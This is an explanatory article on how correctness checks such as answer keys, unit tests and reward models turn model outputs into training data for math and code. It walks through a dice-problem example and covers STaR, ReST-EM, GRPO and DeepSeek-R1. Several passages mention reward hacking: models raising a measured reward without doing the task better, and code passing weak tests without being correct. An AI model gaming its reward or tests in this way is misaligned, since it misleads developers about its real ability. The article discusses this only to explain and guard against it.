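# Correctness as the reward signal for synthetic math and code training data: answer keys, unit tests and outcome reward models

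## How a reward turns model output into training data

Synthetic training data is text generated by a language model and used to train a language model, often a different one. Math and programming suit this method unusually well because a program can often check whether an answer is right, either by comparing it with a known answer to a math problem or by running tests on code. Model output is cheap to generate, but much of it is wrong, so developers run these checks before training on it. The check returns a number, called the reward, which determines which outputs are used for training. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) argues that synthetic code data can only be as good as the system that verifies it.

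Training with such rewards now uses a lot of computing power. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. Not all of that computing uses correctness as its reward, but reinforcement learning spends much of its time on sampling, in which models write answers to be judged.

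### The basic loop

A generator, meaning a model together with its prompt and sampling settings, writes N solutions to a problem. The solutions differ because the model picks each next word partly at random. Each solution receives a reward of 1 or 0. The model being trained, called the student, then learns from the scored solutions. The student may be the generator itself or a separate model. In the notation of *ReSyn* (2026), a question Q comes with a verifier V, and the i-th solution $a_i$ receives the reward $r_i = V(a_i)$.

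How the scored solutions are used depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example text, so the solutions that scored 1 become the examples and the rest are discarded. Practitioners call this recipe rejection sampling. Reinforcement learning can also use the failures. It adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely, then samples again from the adjusted model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarizes this as sampling several answers to several questions, updating the model towards the correct ones, and repeating over the same data. When the reward comes straight from a checking program, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

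The 1 or 0 usually comes from a ground-truth check. For math, a checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored reference answer, the answer key. Developers commonly tell the model to put its answer in a box so that a simple text pattern can find it. Lambert's example asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and the checker compares the boxed answer with 77. For code, the checker runs the program against unit tests, which specify the correct output for a given input. His example is a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, with three tests that check whether inputs 0, 1 and 10 give 0, 1 and 55. Usually the program must pass every test to earn the 1, though some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

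Plenty of mathematics has no simple automatic check. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call data unverifiable if no reasonably simple automatic procedure can verify the answer. Their main case is proofs written in ordinary language, where the answer is the whole argument and judging it takes an expert.

### Eight answers to a dice problem

Suppose a problem asks for the probability that two fair dice sum to an even number. The answer is 1/2, because whatever the first die shows, half the faces of the second make the sum even. The answer key stores this as the string "1/2". A generator writes eight solutions, and the checker is the simplest kind, a program that compares two strings.

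| Samples | Final answer | Reasoning | Is the answer right? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | sound | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | "a sum is either even or odd" | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | sound | yes | 0 |
| 2 | 7/12 | miscounts the outcomes | no | 0 |

The checker keeps five of the eight solutions. It rejects the two wrong ones and also a correct one whose final answer is written as a decimal.

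That rejected solution is a false negative, meaning a correct answer or program that the reward rejects. A false positive is a wrong answer or program that the reward accepts. This batch contains none, but if the key had mistakenly contained 7/12, the same checker would have accepted the two wrong solutions and rejected all six correct ones. Unit tests that cover too few cases can also produce false positives. For example, a function that returns 55 for every n above 1 passes all three of Lambert's Fibonacci tests.

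Two rates describe these errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of noisy rewards, uses z for whether a solution is truly correct and r for the checker's verdict. The true positive rate is the probability that r = 1 when z = 1, and the false positive rate is the probability that r = 1 when z = 0. For the dice batch, the rates are 5/6 and 0, so their difference, J, is 5/6. If J were 0, the checker would accept right and wrong answers at the same rate, and its verdicts would carry no information about correctness.

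The fifth "1/2" is a flawed correct solution, meaning that it reaches the right final answer through faulty reasoning. Its argument treats any two alternatives as equally likely. The same argument would give 1/2 for the probability that the product of the two dice is even, but the true probability is 3/4. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which a solver simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two 6s. Comparing final answers cannot detect flaws like these.

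Mang and colleagues call flawed solutions with correct answers "false positives", as do Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. The definition above excludes these solutions because their answers are correct. By that definition, the dice checker has a false positive rate of zero, even though it lets a bad argument into the training data. How often correct answers come with unsound reasoning seems to depend on difficulty. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports an experiment with grade-school math whose written steps a program can verify. Correct answers and valid steps nearly always went together on problems like those in training, but did so less often as the problems required deeper reasoning than training had covered.

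A better checker fixes part of this. The checker in *SynCo* (2026) accepts numerical and symbolic equivalents of the reference answer, so it would accept "0.5" for 1/2 and keep six of the eight solutions, still including the flawed one.

The dice batch also serves to introduce pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples per problem, counting the c that pass, and averaging the following quantity over problems:

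$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k samples, drawn at random from the n, all fail. With n = 8 and the string-matching count of c = 5, pass@1 is 0.625 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/28, or about 0.89. Counting the "0.5" as correct makes c = 6 and raises the two figures to 0.75 and 0.96. The loop is productive because many samples solve more problems than one does. Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% of their programming problems with a single sample and 70.2% with a hundred, so a generator that fails most of the time can still supply a correct solution to most problems, provided there is a way to pick out the correct ones.

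### Three uses of one reward

The first use of the reward is filtering, which keeps the correct solutions and discards the rest. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes an early dataset that the team built this way. DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions to 114,000 questions, 89,000 of them in math and 20,000 in code, and the team used answer matching and unit tests to discard solutions with incorrect answers. Smaller student models then trained on the remaining solutions, while DeepSeek-R1 itself stayed unchanged. A variant, best-of-N, keeps only the highest-scoring of N solutions. This needs a graded score, because a reward of 1 or 0 leaves the five accepted dice solutions tied.

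The same reward, averaged over many problems, can also compare generators. The dice generator scores 5/8 on its one problem. A second generator that reasoned just as well but always wrote decimals would score 0 under string matching, so a difference in format can decide the ranking. Another way to compare generators is to train a student model on each one's output and test the students, which can produce a different ranking. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B produced better students than DeepSeek-R1 did, even though QwQ-32B itself scored lower on the benchmarks they cared about. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), which trained students to carry out software tasks over many steps, GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest candidate generator, but the students trained on its output performed worst.

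In the third use, the generator is also the student, and the reward is used to update it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that each training step sampled 16 solutions to each of 32 questions and used the rewards on those 512 solutions to update the model. The pipeline later switched to rejection sampling and supervised fine-tuning, so one project can combine the uses. *SynCo* also uses rewards to train a second model, which writes the problems. The solver gets 1.0 for a correct, properly formatted answer, 0.9 for a correct answer with faulty formatting, and 0 for a wrong answer. The problem-writer gets −0.5 for any problem that fails verification.

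The effect of a single grading mistake depends on how the reward is used. When the reward filters examples, the false negative on "0.5" loses one good example out of six, which hardly matters if sampling more takes little compute. When the reward is used for comparison, the mistake lowers the generator's grade. When the reward updates the generator, it can push the model away from the two miscounts and also, for a reason unrelated to probability, from a sound solution.

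### Looking the answer up and predicting the verdict

All of this requires an answer key or a set of tests. Where neither exists, developers can use an outcome reward model, which is trained to read a problem and a complete solution and estimate how likely the final result is to be correct. It learns from solutions already labeled 1 or 0, typically by a ground-truth check on other problems.

On the dice problem, such a model might give the sound solutions 0.9 and the miscounts 0.2 (the numbers are invented). It doesn't match strings, so it need not reject an answer written as "0.5". But it could also give 0.8 to a fluent derivation of the wrong answer, 7/12. Nor is it designed to catch the "either even or odd" argument, because, as Lambert points out, the training labels depend only on the final answer and don't record errors in reasoning. The usual response is a process reward model, which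 scores each step of a solution separately.

DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed reward hacking in large training runs, meaning that the model being trained found ways to raise the measured reward without doing the intended task any better. The earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the company prefers rules wherever they apply because they resist manipulation. Rules can still be exploited, though, as the Fibonacci function that passes a rule-based check by returning 55 for every n above 1 shows.

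The two definitions also don't separate every case cleanly. For questions with a free-form reference answer, DeepSeek-V3's developers used a learned model to judge whether the response matched the reference. Like any learned model, this judge can make mistakes, but unlike an outcome reward model, it is given the reference answer. Mang and colleagues use the term "outcome reward model" more loosely, for any reward based only on the final answer, including plain checkers.

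### Four views of what the reward should be

Developers and researchers disagree about how much to rely on learned judges of correctness. DeepSeek holds that the reward should come from ground-truth checks, using answer keys for math and tests for code. Others put more trust in a learned judge of outcomes, which can score solutions when no answer key is available. Lambert traces this approach to a 2021 paper by Cobbe and colleagues, who introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and trained models to label solutions correct or incorrect.

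Mang and colleagues argue that a correct answer is not enough and that the reward must also judge the reasoning. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The fourth view is that correctness matters less than the other three assume. In their later work, Guha and colleagues tried many ways of verifying and filtering answers, and none gave a significant improvement. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that student models improved even when they were trained only on model-written solutions that ended in wrong answers.

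## The case for rewarding answers that match a key

Once someone records the correct answer to a problem, a program can grade any number of attempts at it. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 512 solutions per step. That comes to about 5.3 million graded solutions to math, code and logic problems, far more than a team of mathematicians could read.

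Supporters also consider a key less open to reward hacking than a learned score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the absence of reward model error the main advantage of verifiable rewards. It concedes one remaining failure, solutions that pass the check without being correct, such as code that exploits weak tests. Math offers less room for this. However fluent, confident or full of theorems a solution to the dice problem is, the checker only compares one short expression with "1/2". Style therefore doesn't affect the reward, but guesses and bad arguments can still get through, as the "either even or odd" solution did.

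### How a program compares two answers

The argument assumes that the comparison works, but comparing raw strings often fails. The answers in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, include fractions, roots, intervals and polynomials, each of which can be written in many ways. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) sets out a typical procedure in four steps.

The program first looks for the last boxed expression in the solution or, if there is none, for an explicit phrase such as "the final answer is". It then puts the extracted answer and the key into a standard notation, writing fractions and roots in a single form and removing units, degree signs, currency symbols and the commas in large numbers. If the results still differ but both are numbers, the program compares their values and tolerates a difference of one millionth, so "0.5" and "1/2" match at this step if they haven't already. If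 there is still no match, it subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies, and accepts the answer if the result is zero, which would match (x + 1)² with x² + 2x + 1. Some model output makes this simplification extremely slow, so the program stops it after five seconds.

At each step, the designer has to choose between risking accepting wrong answers and risking rejecting correct ones. Some checkers use the last number in the solution when they find no boxed answer. *Entropy Regularization* avoids this because a digit in the reasoning may happen to equal the key. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark of university competition problems, is also strict and marks an answer wrong whenever the algebra software cannot parse it. Meta's *CWM* (2025) is more lenient. It runs two checkers and rewards an answer if either one accepts it, which helps correct answers in odd notation get through but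 also rewards wrong answers that either checker accepts by mistake.

Small details of the checking software can also affect the result. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that Math-Verify, a widely used open-source checker, could alter the key while parsing it unless the key was first put in a box. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of such programs, had to use a single version of one parsing component because its behaviour differed between versions.

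Rule-based checkers can also fail to recognize equivalent answers that are expressed differently. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which describes these checkers as the dominant choice in math training, gives the example of "180 minutes" where the key has "3 hours". *When2Think* (2026) therefore pairs Math-Verify with a second checker that can use a language model when the algebraic check is inconclusive. This helps with differences in wording but brings back some of the learned judgment that the key was supposed to replace.

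### Training a model on its own correct solutions

The early experiments tested whether an answer key could replace worked solutions written by people, which are much scarcer than answers. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a handful of worked examples in its prompt. GPT-J wrote a solution to every training question. The researchers kept the solutions that reached the right answer, fine-tuned GPT-J on them, and used the improved model to write the next batch. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original GPT-J to limit overfitting.

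This loop stalls because the model gets no training examples from questions it never answers correctly. When the model failed a question, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint from the training example, so the text looked like an unaided solution.

On addition problems, the hints made progress much faster. Accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round, and after 16 rounds overall accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%. A model trained on 10,000 sums without written reasoning reached 76.3%. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the hints made little difference. Accuracy was 10.1% without them and 10.7% with them, compared with 5.8% for a GPT-J trained to give answers directly. These are low scores, but training used no human-written solutions beyond the few in the prompt.

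Zelikman and colleagues also tested their method on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. Accuracy reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times as large. But a random guess matches the key a fifth of the time, even when the reasoning is wrong, and the researchers warned that tasks where guessing often succeeds produce many poor explanations. Keys work better when the answer is hard to guess, as most numbers and formulas are.

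STaR took only one unaided solution per question, because sampling more freely had produced more right answers with wrong reasoning and had made the trained models worse. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* that sampling many solutions helped. They first fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on GSM8K's human-written solutions, then drew 100 solutions per training question. They discarded solutions with a wrong final answer or faulty arithmetic and kept one for each distinct list of equations. Finally, they trained the original model on the human solutions and the remaining model solutions. Fine-tuning before sampling and checking the arithmetic may explain why free sampling helped here but hurt GPT-J in STaR.

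This recipe, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 35.9% to 41.7% on GSM8K and the 13-billion model from 43.0% to 49.1%. The 33-billion model didn't improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). An average of 89 out of 100 of its solutions were correct, but they contained only 2.8 distinct lists of equations per question, against about 5.3 for the smaller models. When Yuan and colleagues pooled solutions from several models, the 7-billion model reached 49.3%. The student's gain therefore depended largely on the variety among the correct solutions.

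In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied the loop to larger models and harder problems under the name ReST-EM. Google's PaLM 2 wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems, and the researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the data. Each round fine-tuned the original model, as in STaR, but ReST-EM did not use hints, which in preliminary trials had produced many more solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning.

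MATH accuracy rose by about 6 points for both the small and the large PaLM 2. The large model reached 41.9% in the third round, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem, so some of the gain came from generating data with the improved model. Singh and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison with human-written solutions, using about 5,000 questions with one solution each. Training on the model's solutions gave better results. They suggested that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would already generate.

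On APPS, however, a second round made test performance worse, although performance on the training problems kept rising. APPS is a set of programming problems with fewer than a third as many training problems as MATH, and Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting. A key makes it easy to collect new correct solutions, but the number of problems with keys still limits what the model can learn from them.

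### Why keeping what passes works

Singh and colleagues justify the loop as a case of expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between estimating something unobserved and improving a model given the estimate. With a reward of 1 or 0 the derivation is short. Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters θ writes solution y to problem x, and let r(x, y) be the checker's verdict. The probability of an accepted solution is

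$$P_\theta(x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The aim is to raise the logarithm of this quantity. Nobody can compute the sum directly, because it runs over every text the model could write. But for any probability distribution q that covers only accepted solutions, Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound:

$$\log P_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y)}$$

The expectation step holds the model fixed at its current parameters $\theta_t$ and picks the q that makes the bound as high as possible:

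$$q(y) = \frac{p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{P_{\theta_t}(x)}$$

This is the model's own distribution with the rejected solutions removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Sampling solutions and discarding the failures draws from exactly this distribution. Putting it into the bound gives $\log P_{\theta_t}(x)$, so the bound equals the target at this point.

The maximization step holds q fixed and updates the model's parameters θ. Only the term $\sum_y q(y) \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ depends on θ, and maximizing it makes the accepted solutions more probable, which is what supervised fine-tuning does. Since the bound started equal to the target and can never exceed it, the target must rise by at least as much as the bound.

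In the dice example, q gives each of the five accepted solutions a weight of 1/5, including the one with the bad argument, and gives zero weight to the sound solution that answered "0.5". The proof guarantees a higher chance of passing the checker only on the training problems, and only if the samples represent the model's distribution well and the fine-tuning succeeds. Performance on new problems can still fall, as it did on APPS.

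The same procedure is also a simple form of reinforcement learning. A policy-gradient method changes the parameters in the direction that most increases the expected reward, which here equals $P_\theta(x)$. Because the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p,

$$\nabla_\theta P_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

A rejected solution has r = 0, so it adds nothing to the gradient, while an accepted one adds the gradient of its log-probability, just as fine-tuning on it would. Zelikman and colleagues had already noted this connection for STaR.

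The equivalence is exact only while the samples come from the current model. ReST-EM keeps training on one fixed batch, whereas standard reinforcement learning keeps drawing new samples. ReST-EM's working objective also omits the division by $P_{\theta_t}(x)$, which gives more weight to problems with more accepted solutions. The limit of ten solutions per problem partly corrects for this. More generally, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) treats rejection-sampling fine-tuning and several other training methods as direct or simplified forms of reinforcement learning.

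### Adding a penalty for wrong answers

In all these recipes, a wrong solution has no effect on the model. Full reinforcement learning can push the model away from it. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly published post-training recipe, introduced the name RLVR for doing this with a checker. The starting point was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer. The Tülu team kept the objective and replaced the reward model with a verification function v:

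$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term measures how far the model has moved from a reference version of itself, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The team credited earlier work with using the method for math alone. Its contribution was to make the method one stage of training a general-purpose model and to add instructions that a program can check. Scores on GSM8K improved while performance on other tasks held steady.

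Tülu 3 used an established algorithm, PPO, which normally trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of solutions to the same problem and compares them with one another. Each solution's advantage, the number that determines how strongly training favours or discourages it, is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

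$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

For the eight dice solutions under string matching, the mean is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{5/8 \times 3/8}$, or about 0.484. An accepted solution therefore gets 0.375/0.484, about +0.77, and a rejected one gets −0.625/0.484, about −1.29. The last column shows the same group under a checker that recognizes equivalent forms.

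| Samples | Final answer | Reasoning | Advantage, string matching | Advantage, equivalents accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | sound | +0.77 | +0.58 |
| 1 | 1/2 | "a sum is either even or odd" | +0.77 | +0.58 |
| 1 | 0.5 | sound | −1.29 | +0.58 |
| 2 | 7/12 | miscounts the outcomes | −1.29 | −1.73 |

With string matching, training discourages the sound solution that answers "0.5" as much as the miscounts, and encourages the flawed one that answers "1/2" as much as the good arguments. As before, the better checker fixes only the first error.

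*Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the general formula for a reward r of 1 or 0. If a share p of solutions passes, the advantage is (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)). A false negative therefore does the most harm on easy problems. If a checker wrongly rejects one of 16 solutions and accepts the rest, the rejected one gets an advantage of −3.87, while each of the others gets +0.26. Rejection sampling would only have lost one of the 16 examples.

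The formula also implies that the strength of the learning signal varies with √(p(1 − p)), which peaks when half the solutions pass. When all pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. This can affect a large part of a dataset. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, sampled solutions to problems in the DeepMath collection from a 7-billion-parameter math model. The model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost always failed about 18%. Zelikman and colleagues used hints because their model couldn't learn from problems it never solved, and GRPO has the same limitation.

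Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that GRPO with a verifiable reward amounts to contrasting accepted samples with rejected ones, and that repeating it raises the probability of success above the reference model's. "Success" here means passing the check, so the result applies to real correctness only as far as the checker is right.

### What DeepSeek built on the key

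DeepSeek tested this idea with DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The company suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to placing the reasoning and the answer between the required tags, but it did not assess the reasoning itself. The company's math data for reinforcement learning consisted of 26,000 problems whose answers were numbers, expressions or equations. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

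Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The solutions grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches. The experiment shows that a reward based on final results can be enough for a very large gain, whether the training created new ability or drew out what the pretrained model could already do. It doesn't establish that keys are better than a learned reward, because there was no parallel run with one.

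R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore alternated between the two ways of using a key:

1. DeepSeek collected a few thousand readable examples. R1-Zero wrote candidate solutions, the algebra library SymPy helped to filter out wrong answers, and people and another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the rest in a more natural style. The pretrained model was then fine-tuned on these examples.
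2. Reinforcement learning followed, with rule-based rewards and a bonus for keeping to one language. The bonus slightly lowered performance, and DeepSeek accepted that in exchange for readability.
3. The resulting model wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. For some problems that rules could not grade, DeepSeek-V3 compared the solution with the reference answer. Together with some 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, these became the data for another round of fine-tuning.
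4. A last stage of reinforcement learning used rules for reasoning problems and learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models on the 800,000 examples, so the solutions that passed helped train models other than the one that wrote them. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU-hours, or about $10,000 of $294,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. Those totals exclude pretraining the base model.

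DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of the reasoning rewards because of reward hacking, and also because these models take substantial computing power to retrain and complicate the pipeline. A rule-based checker needs no GPU memory, although it can be slow enough that DeepSeek scheduled the checks alongside other work.

The evidence on reward hacking is less direct. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in one run, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. The final training stage therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. But the helpfulness model was trained on comparisons between responses to non-reasoning questions. Its failure is a good reason to distrust learned scores under heavy optimization, but a weaker reason to reject an outcome reward model trained to predict correctness.

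### Learning more from wrong solutions

GRPO uses wrong solutions, but crudely, since it discourages every step of a failed solution, even the good ones. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) measured how much more a model can learn from a failed solution when training can locate the mistake.

They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems with solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, and fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on growing amounts of this data. On MATH, the error rate fell roughly in proportion to the data size raised to the power −0.05, so doubling the data removed only about 3% of the errors. Next, they had the fine-tuned model solve the same problems and trained on the solutions that matched the reference answers. This worked as well as doubling the number of synthetic problems. The advantage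 was smaller but still present with only one solution per problem. The self-written solutions were also more probable under the original model, which supports Singh and colleagues' explanation.

Adding more of the model's own correct solutions eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to wrong or irrelevant steps in solutions that still reach the right answer. When they inserted such steps into accepted solutions, the model trained on them did worse than the one it was meant to improve on.

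To use the failures, the researchers built on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make one text more probable than another. Pairing a correct solution with an arbitrary wrong one did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning, so they looked for where each failed solution went wrong. They had the model write several continuations from every step and used the answer check to estimate the chance of still finishing correctly. They cut the solution off at the first step where this chance was lowest and trained the model to prefer a correct solution to the truncated failure.

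A solution to the dice problem that ends in 7/12, for instance, might first state that there are 36 equally likely outcomes, and then that 21 of them give an even sum. Continuations from the first step would often reach 1/2, while those from the second would nearly all reach 21/36, or 7/12. The method would therefore identify the count as the error, without a human or learned judge reading the argument.

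Training this way matched the effect of having eight times as many synthetic problems, though accuracy rose far less than eightfold. The method takes much more sampling, because every step of every failed solution needs its own continuations. Even so, it considerably strengthens the case for answer keys, because checking the final answers of enough continuations yields information about individual steps.

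Deng and colleagues propose a simpler method, Trajectory Fusion (TrajFusion), that needs no additional samples. It joins one or more wrong solutions to a correct one, with short remarks between them that acknowledge the error. The student learns to reproduce the whole sequence. TrajFusion includes more wrong solutions when a larger share of the samples failed and when the failed samples gave more distinct wrong answers. If no samples failed, the example is the same as in ordinary rejection sampling.

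With 100,000 fused training examples, Meta's LLaMA3-8B scored 51.4% on MATH, compared with 48.5% for rejection sampling on the same questions and correct solutions. On the easier GSM8K, the difference was only 0.4 points. Variety mattered here too. In a separate comparison, choosing failures with different wrong answers gave 43.2% on MATH, compared with 40.7% for failures that repeated the most common wrong answer. The fused examples are longer, so the student also trains on more text per question, which may account for part of the improvement.

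Both methods depend on the checker to identify wrong answers correctly as well as right ones. A string matcher would count "0.5" and "7/12" as two different wrong answers to the dice problem. TrajFusion could then present the correct solution ending in "0.5" as a mistake, followed by a remark that the student should reconsider.

### Which recipes are in use in 2026

Rejection sampling and GRPO are both still in use. In February 2026, Deng and colleagues described rejection sampling as widely adopted for building math training data. Their version samples 16 solutions per problem and drops any problem without a correct one, whereas STaR would give the model a hint.

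Many studies of other questions now use GRPO with an answer check as a standard method. *PreFT* (2026), a study of efficient fine-tuning, uses it on GSM8K and MATH with four solutions per problem and no penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) gives 1 point for a matching answer and 0.1 for correct formatting, and trains with a GRPO variant called DAPO. There are now enough variants that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) tries to unify three of them through the group's standard deviation. The variants change how training weights the rewards within a group, but those rewards still come from comparing answers with a key.

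## The case for running generated code against tests

A programming problem has no single correct text to match, unlike a math problem with one short expression in its answer key. A loop, a recursive function and a matrix formula can all compute the nth Fibonacci number while sharing almost no text, and changing one character in any of them can make it wrong. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang et al., 2022) cites earlier studies in which similarity to a reference program was a very poor guide to whether a program worked. Running a program tests its behavior instead of its text, so a correct program can pass however it is written.

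Tests are also harder to pass by luck than multiple-choice questions, because a program has to produce the right output for every test input. Developers who have one correct program can create tests automatically by running it on new inputs and recording the results. When a program fails, the model can use the error message in a second attempt. The main weakness is that tests may not cover every case, which is how the faulty Fibonacci function passed.

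### From a problem statement to a verdict

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Themis*, automated the routine that contest organizers follow by hand. In one of their example problems, Tanya stands beside a row of up to 50 boxes, each holding 1 to 50 candies of a single color. Moving to the next box takes a second. Each box she eats from must hold more candies than the last one and a different color. The program must print the shortest time in which she can eat at least k candies, or −1 if she can't. The route from this text to a reward has six steps:

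1. A language model turns the limits in the statement into a small program, the validator, which accepts or rejects a proposed input.
2. The model writes a second program that generates inputs, including ordinary cases, extreme ones and deliberately difficult ones. One extreme case has 50 boxes with a single green candy each and a target of 2,000, so the answer should be −1.
3. The validator removes malformed inputs, and a reference solution runs on the rest to produce the expected outputs. The language model never has to predict an output itself.
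4. Running every test on every sample would cost too much, so models of several sizes write wrong solutions, and the pipeline favors the tests that expose them. It also keeps the longest and shortest inputs.
5. During training, the student writes four candidate programs for the problem.
6. A judging system runs each candidate on the chosen tests and compares its output with the expected one. The results determine the reward.

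With the best test-writing model, the pipeline produced enough tests for 95% of the problems. The tests caught 93% of the wrong programs in a collection, more than the original tests did. Models had written those programs in the same way as in step 4, so the 93% figure may overstate how well the tests catch other mistakes. Adding the new tests to datasets that had too few improved benchmark results by 3 to 5% on average.

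The run in step 6 takes place in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which faulty code can't damage the machine. In *DeepCoder* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025), each round of training covered 1,024 problems and needed more than 100 sandboxes working in parallel. Every test had a time limit of 6 to 12 seconds, so an endless loop counted as a failure. Checking math answers took almost no time.

### How execution entered code generation

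*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes a DeepMind system that used tests to filter its own programs. AlphaCode wrote up to millions of programs per contest problem but could submit only ten. Running the programs on the example tests in the problem statement eliminated about 99% of them, which could still leave tens of thousands. A second model then wrote additional inputs, without expected outputs. The system grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on these inputs and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest. This order worked best, perhaps because correct programs behave alike while wrong ones fail in many different ways. In ten simulated Codeforces contests, AlphaCode ranked on average within the top 54.3% of participants.

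Li and colleagues also needed better tests to measure their progress. They altered existing test inputs, for instance by changing numbers or swapping characters, and kept a new input only if 30 correct programs gave the same output. They dropped evaluation problems whose tests all had the same expected output, because a program that always prints "YES" could pass them. In samples they checked by hand, the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell from 62% to 4%.

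AlphaCode's filter still relied on the examples in the problem statement. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, removed even those and had one model write both the programs and the tests. Since either could be wrong, CodeT looks for agreement between them. It puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into a group and multiplies the number of programs in the group, $|S_x|$, by the number of tests they pass, $|S_y|$:

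$$f(S) = |S_x|\,|S_y|$$

In an example where the task is to square a number, two programs pass the same three tests, so each scores 2 × 3 = 6. Another program passes four tests, but no other program passes the same four, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT chooses one of the pair, even though the other program passes more tests. Choosing programs this way raised the pass@1 of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval, a set of hand-written Python problems, and from 0.7% to 2.1% on the much harder CodeContests problems.

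The method assumes that wrong programs rarely agree by chance. That assumption fails if the model misreads a problem the same way every time, because its programs and tests will then agree on the wrong behavior. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to decide which generated tests to keep.

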